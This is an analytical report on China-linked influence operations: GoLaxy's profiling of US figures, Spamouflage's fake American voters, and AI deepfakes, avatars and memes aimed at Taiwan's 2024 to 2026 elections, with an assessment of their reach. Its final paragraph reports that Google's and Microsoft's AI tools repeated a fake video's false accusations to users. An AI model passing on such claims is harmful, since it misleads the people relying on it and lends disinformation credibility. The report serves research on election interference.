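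Other Chinese users of ChatGPT had more conventional intelligence aims. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) described one group whose marketing material advertised "fake social media campaigns and social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources". An earlier group claimed that its software sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. The recruiters show that Chinese operators sometimes combine fake accounts with spying, but they were looking for individual sources and had no need to know what voters in general thought about the border.

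A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave a rare view of how such operators plan their work. One group, probably employed by a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. The group asked ChatGPT to help edit its work reports, including one about Facebook that recommended "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences", along with advertising and believable everyday personas. This is very close to what the 2024 questions would have been at best, a way for operators to try out topics and see what people respond to. The Facebook report, though, recommended testing to increase reach, and most of the group's posts still got little or no engagement.

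The largest body of evidence on Chinese data collection comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked its internal documents to the outside, where researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained them. Goldstein and Benson have since made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the company scrapes millions of pieces of data from social platforms, builds psychological profiles, and then uses generative AI to run personas designed for individual targets. Benson and Goldstein (2026) briefly give the same account in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*.

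According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), GoLaxy claimed to have profiled 117 current and former members of Congress. It also tracked more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The documents don't show how detailed the profiles were or what the company did with them. GoLaxy denied building a psychological profiling tool or a bot network, and said it relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially target US officials.

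These files are about influential people and activists, and contain nothing like a survey of American voters. By contrast, The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reported that GoLaxy's database held about 23 million household registration records from Taiwan, roughly one for every resident.

GoLaxy could conceivably have been connected to the fake voters, since most of the dated GoLaxy documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the accounts took on their American personas in early 2023. But former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States, and no published report on the leak ties the company to Microsoft's finding. The files are more useful as a guide to what Chinese agencies could buy. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing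 Influence* (2026) places GoLaxy in a large for-profit industry that monitors public opinion, mostly inside China but increasingly on Western platforms. A customer of that industry would have little need for a few fake voters to ask their followers questions.

Reporting on the 2026 midterms has added little about data collection. Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* on 29 October that nobody had publicly identified visible Chinese activity aimed at the elections. Cook warned that researchers had hardly examined two possible channels, the messaging app WeChat and Chinese AI models. The next day, Graphika announced that it had found Spamouflage accounts again posing as American voters on X (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

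Four of the accounts Graphika flagged were promoting personas styled as Trump supporters. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, told Tang that there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". The embassy again denied interfering in US elections. Graphika said the tactics closely resembled those of 2024, but Tang described divisive posts and attacks on the integrity of elections and did not mention questions to followers.

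## AI-generated content in Taiwan's 2024 election

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. Microsoft's April report described several kinds of AI content (images, audio or video that AI generated or altered) aimed at the election. Much of it attacked William Lai (Lai Ching-te), the candidate of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist. Lai won by more than 900,000 votes, but the DPP lost its legislative majority.

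### The Terry Gou forgeries

Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, ran for president as an independent, withdrew in November 2023 and did not formally endorse anyone. Around the new year, a letter in Gou's name circulated online, urging people to vote for one of the remaining candidates. MyGoPen, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, labelled it false on 1 January, and the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked it on 11 January. Gou's campaign called the letter a fake and said it would take legal action.

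On election day, Spamouflage posted videos in which a voice like Gou's endorsed the same candidate. Microsoft reported that YouTube acted before the videos reached a significant number of users, but it didn't give a view count or say who had forged the letter.

Microsoft thought the voice was "likely" AI-generated because Gou had never made the statement. That is a good reason to call the recordings fake, but an impersonator could also have made them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center went further with a different recording, in which Lai seemed to call himself "immoral Lai" and admit that the DPP was full of scandals. According to Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, the center first noticed that no news outlet had reported such an extraordinary remark, then sent the recording to forensic experts and concluded that the voice was synthetic.

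### News anchors and the "secret history" of Tsai Ing-wen

Spamouflage had used AI-generated news anchors since at least February 2023, and Microsoft saw more of them in the months before April 2024. The operators made them with CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. One anchor appeared in several Mandarin and English videos that blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. Others appeared in campaigns about Taiwanese officials.

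In the best-documented Taiwanese case, a 318-page document called *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen* appeared online in December 2023, accusing the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. It puzzled researchers at Doublethink Lab in Taiwan at first. "Nobody's reading a spammy book that someone spammed into their email," Tim Niven of the lab told *Foreign Policy*, in a remark quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The researchers soon worked out that the book was a script for AI-generated presenters, which read sections aloud and cited it as an authority.

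*As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), by the Australian security think tank ASPI, counted at least 490 YouTube videos that referred to the book. Channels linked to Spamouflage posted them between 4 and 10 January, after which YouTube suspended all of the channels. Some of the makers used CapCut. At least one video appeared to include a talking portrait that the American company D-ID offers only to paying subscribers. Another seemed to come from an app by the Chinese company Mobvoi. Ferenczy and Lau's *From Taipei to Brussels* (2025) reports that Doublethink Lab counted over 20 versions. The two counts are probably compatible, since the operators could upload the same version many times.

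The book's author used the pseudonym Lin Leshu, and nobody has identified the person or people behind it. But there are several clues:

- The text contained errors typical of software that converts simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, into the traditional characters used in Taiwan.
- The file's remaining metadata named a word processor that few people outside mainland China use.
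- Someone uploaded the book to Zenodo, a research archive where Spamouflage-linked operators had earlier posted a document claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States.
- Accounts spreading anti-DPP material had taken part in older Spamouflage campaigns against Guo Wengui and Yan Limeng.

ASPI also noted that these accounts tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time. This is weak evidence, because Taiwan is in the same time zone.

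### The countdown memes and the question of who made what

In December 2023, Spamouflage promoted AI-generated memes that counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP from power. Some of the memes accused Lai of embezzling from a public infrastructure program. They were written in simplified characters, which Taiwanese readers could immediately recognize as odd. The operators of the fake Trump supporter accounts made a similar mistake when they accidentally used Mandarin. Microsoft gave no figures for how many people saw the memes.

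Spamouflage made only some of the AI content it spread. Microsoft's timeline of the election campaign lists it as creating content in two operations and amplifying several other pieces. The difference matters for judging China's use of AI, because reposting a fake takes no skill with AI, and its maker could be a Taiwanese partisan with no connection to Beijing.

Several fakes from the same weeks have no known author. In late December a fake video showed Rob Wittman, a US congressman, endorsing Lai. Li reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center traced the footage to a 2022 Washington television interview about Ukraine, which someone had dubbed with a synthetic voice. His lips did not always match the words, but few Taiwanese viewers knew what Wittman sounded like. The video probably started on a private TikTok account before spreading to Reddit, Facebook and PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum.

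Another video had an AI-generated host repeat old rumors that Lai had mistresses and children with them. The center found 101 accounts that posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had first posted between September and December 2022, and almost none had posted anything else. This is strong evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who was in charge. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, had boosted the AI videos, which then reached local Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs.

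### Microsoft's "first time" claim

Microsoft wrote that Taiwan's election was the first time it had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Another state could have done so earlier without Microsoft noticing, or without leaving enough evidence for Microsoft to identify it.

People had already shared AI-generated fake audio of the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová during Slovakia's 2023 election. Two weeks after making its "first time" claim, Microsoft cited the clip as an example of unusually convincing AI content. It did not name any state behind the clip, so the Slovak case is not a counterexample to its claim.

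Taiwan's own campaign had earlier examples too. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing*, the Investigation Bureau concluded that one audio file was most likely synthetic. In November 2023, an obscure YouTube account posted a deepfake of Lai commenting on a possible alliance between two opposition parties. China-linked operators had also aimed AI-generated memes at the United States in the summer of 2023, some critical of the Biden administration. Microsoft evidently didn't count these as attempts to influence an election. That is reasonable, but it shows that the claim depends on what counts as such an attempt.

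The Wall Street Journal's *China Is Targeting U.S. Voters and Taiwan With AI-Powered Disinformation* more cautiously described the tactics as "among the first uncovered" that directly tied generative AI to a covert state operation against foreign voters.

### Reach and effect

Microsoft summarized its view in the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Near the end of the report, it repeated that AI-generated content had little impact on audiences, but added that China's experiments "may prove effective down the line".

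In its next election report, on 17 April 2024, Microsoft wrote that AI content from Russia, Iran and China had rarely reached far on social media and had deceived people in only a few cases. Fake news stories carrying a real news organization's logo got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video Microsoft had assessed. By August, Microsoft had found that nearly all the actors it followed had tried AI content, and that many had gone back to crude edits, misleading captions and stolen logos.

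According to the April report, real footage with a little AI added is more convincing than a wholly synthetic video, and fake audio is more convincing than fake video. People are also easier to fool in private messages, where others can't point out the flaws, and when they don't know the person being imitated. The Wittman video fits this pattern well, since it added a fake voice to real footage of a man most of its audience had never heard speak. The anchors fit it badly because they were entirely synthetic and appeared in public.

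These conclusions cover many countries and are not measurements of the Taiwanese campaign. Microsoft also sells generative AI, so it has some interest in finding that the technology does little harm. But evidence from researchers who followed the Taiwanese election mostly supports the conclusions.

ASPI thought Chinese operations as a whole probably had minimal impact, and credited Taiwan's fact-checkers and civil society groups. It thought the DPP more likely lost its majority because of discontent over domestic policy and the cost of living. A weekly monitoring report, *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), attributed 1.87% of social media discussion in the week to 6 January (41,733 of about 2.2 million items) to troll accounts. Some of those items had nothing to do with AI.

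The *Secret History* had over 27,000 downloads, according to Ferenczy and Lau. Even if each download had moved one vote from Lai to the runner-up, the margin would have shrunk by only about 54,000 votes, or roughly 6%. The real effect was surely much smaller, since journalists, researchers and bots download such files too. This calculation leaves out people who only watched the videos, and nobody has published a reliable figure for them.

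On 7 January, an anonymous user posted a forged DNA test that required no AI and purported to show that Lai had an illegitimate child. ASPI attributed its spread to a second China-based network, separate from Spamouflage, and found nearly 20,000 mentions of the supposed son by inauthentic accounts, over 13,000 of them on the eve of the election. The Taiwanese newspaper *China Times* reported the allegation. Brookings' *What lessons can Taiwan share with the world on election interference* notes that a Taiwanese research group ranked the illegitimate son among the five biggest rumors of the campaign. But the AI-generated host in the mistress video spread much the same story, which was already about a decade old, so nobody can say how much of the rumor's success came from the forged test, the video or plain gossip.

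Doublethink Lab was the most cautious about how much effect China had. When it presented its findings six days after the vote, its analysts said they found it difficult to separate genuine public opinion from manipulation, Taiwan News reported. They did not reach a conclusion about the extent of China's influence. The election result doesn't show it either, because a campaign can change some votes and still fail to defeat its target.

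### AI content aimed at other countries

The rest of the AI content in the April report had targets outside Taiwan. Within days of the Maui fires, Spamouflage began posting its "weather weapon" story, with the AI-generated pictures, on dozens of websites and platforms. Microsoft later used these pictures to argue that people are easier to deceive when they are frightened or when the facts of a breaking story are unclear. That is plausible, but Microsoft published no evidence that the pictures deceived many people.

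AI-generated memes about the Fukushima wastewater came from both Chinese government officials and covert accounts. In Canada, a campaign that harassed members of parliament used altered videos to make a Chinese dissident appear to say inflammatory things about the government.

The only use of AI that Microsoft reported in the fake American voter accounts was to help make some of the visuals. It did not report that AI wrote the posts, generated the questions or ran the accounts. The Wall Street Journal's headline describes both US voters and Taiwan as targets of "AI-powered disinformation", which is fair for the campaign in Taiwan but misleading for the American one.

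### Early warning or overstated danger

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from Taiwan's election, which some saw as an early warning. ASPI expected China to improve its methods and use them on countries that were more divided and less well prepared. It wanted AI companies to check their customers more carefully, and suggested that governments consider making the companies liable for election interference. Li called the videos a disturbing trend and reported that the Taiwan FactCheck Center could make a good-quality AI film in under thirty minutes with ordinary online software. Ferenczy and Lau, writing for a European audience, presented the *Secret History* as proof that AI saves propagandists time and money.

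Others have emphasized how little the content achieved. Recorded Future's *Malign Influence Threats Mount Ahead of US 2024 Elections* (August 2024) described Spamouflage as still producing large amounts of material with low impact. The security company thought China was unlikely to attempt the kind of large-scale operation in the United States that the company had seen in Taiwan, which combined hacking with propaganda. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025) took a middle position, saying that the campaign had failed to change the outcome but had added to political polarization.

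Both sides can accept the same facts about January 2024 but disagree about what was holding the operations back. If operators lacked the time or skill to make enough material, cheaper and better AI would soon make them more dangerous. But Spamouflage already had plenty of material and hardly any audience, so another 490 videos were unlikely to help it much, and the skeptics have the better argument about 2024. To make such operations more dangerous, AI would have to help them win an audience, for example by making fake people more believable or videos more entertaining.

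One sign that it could came in late 2023, when ASPI found a separate network of YouTube channels, also originating in China, that used AI-generated voiceovers to promote stories such as China winning the technology war with the United States. The network had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its channels had time to build a following, whereas YouTube removed the *Secret History* channels within about a week.

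### The 2025 recall vote and the 2026 local elections

AI tools have become far more capable since then. In July 2025, during a campaign to recall legislators, AI-manipulated videos falsely showed Tsai endorsing the recall vote. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025) recorded thousands of interactions and a possible link to China.

The numbers were much larger for the local elections of 28 November 2026. BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found that a China-linked network had published over 500 fake videos about the DPP in a year, according to a Chinese-language summary by 洪 (2026), *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. Most carried the same watermark or came from accounts with the same name. Together they had tens of millions of views, more than half of them in the last four months before the vote.

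Some of the videos contained lies, such as that Lai held a US green card and would flee if war broke out. The most widely shared one put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Others just mocked their targets, for instance by dressing Lai in a McDonald's uniform or making Tsai dance. Such videos can spread without fooling anyone, so Microsoft's finding that deepfakes rarely deceive people is little evidence of how well these videos work.

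The operators repeated old mistakes. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified characters, and many displayed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. Some had links to a Chinese company that Taiwan's security service had already accused of running influence operations.

Better language tools should make such slips rarer. In *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, Jao (2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles, in which someone had left part of an AI prompt. The prompt was an instruction to rewrite an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. The operators deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history. Jao also notes that a China-based network that Meta removed in 2026 still appeared to rely on manual work.

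Fake personas have also improved. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab studied accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities before gradually introducing politics. According to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a summary of a New York Times story on the research, some accounts posted AI-generated images on Instagram for months before turning to politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. The researchers called some of them "cyberborgs" because they combined AI-generated images with posts by human operators. They found no evidence of the individually targeted messages that GoLaxy had been exploring.

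The official figures warrant more caution. Reuters reported in *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) that Taiwan had flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as part of a suspected Chinese campaign. Officials also counted 2,150 AI videos aimed at the vote, according to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026). Meta removed the accounts but called them low-quality fakes. The company said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers, according to *Тайвань повідомляє Meta про спроби тисяч облікових записів, пов'язаних з Китаєм*, a Ukrainian version of the Reuters story by Сизов (2026).

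On 4 December, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's finding that posts from 100 other suspected accounts on Threads had attracted more than 25 million views. That total covers all of the accounts' posts, so it doesn't measure views of AI content alone.

Fakes also came from domestic sources. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and had referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China because the people behind it hid their locations. Experts told Chew that the purpose may be to spread distrust of democracy more than to help a particular candidate, in which case vote counts would be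 the wrong measure of success.

The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the claim that AI content from influence operations can't find an audience, though nobody has measured whether the content changes votes. It also suggests that these operations can now reach people through AI tools, a route that hardly existed in January 2024. Shortly before the US midterms, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims to users.
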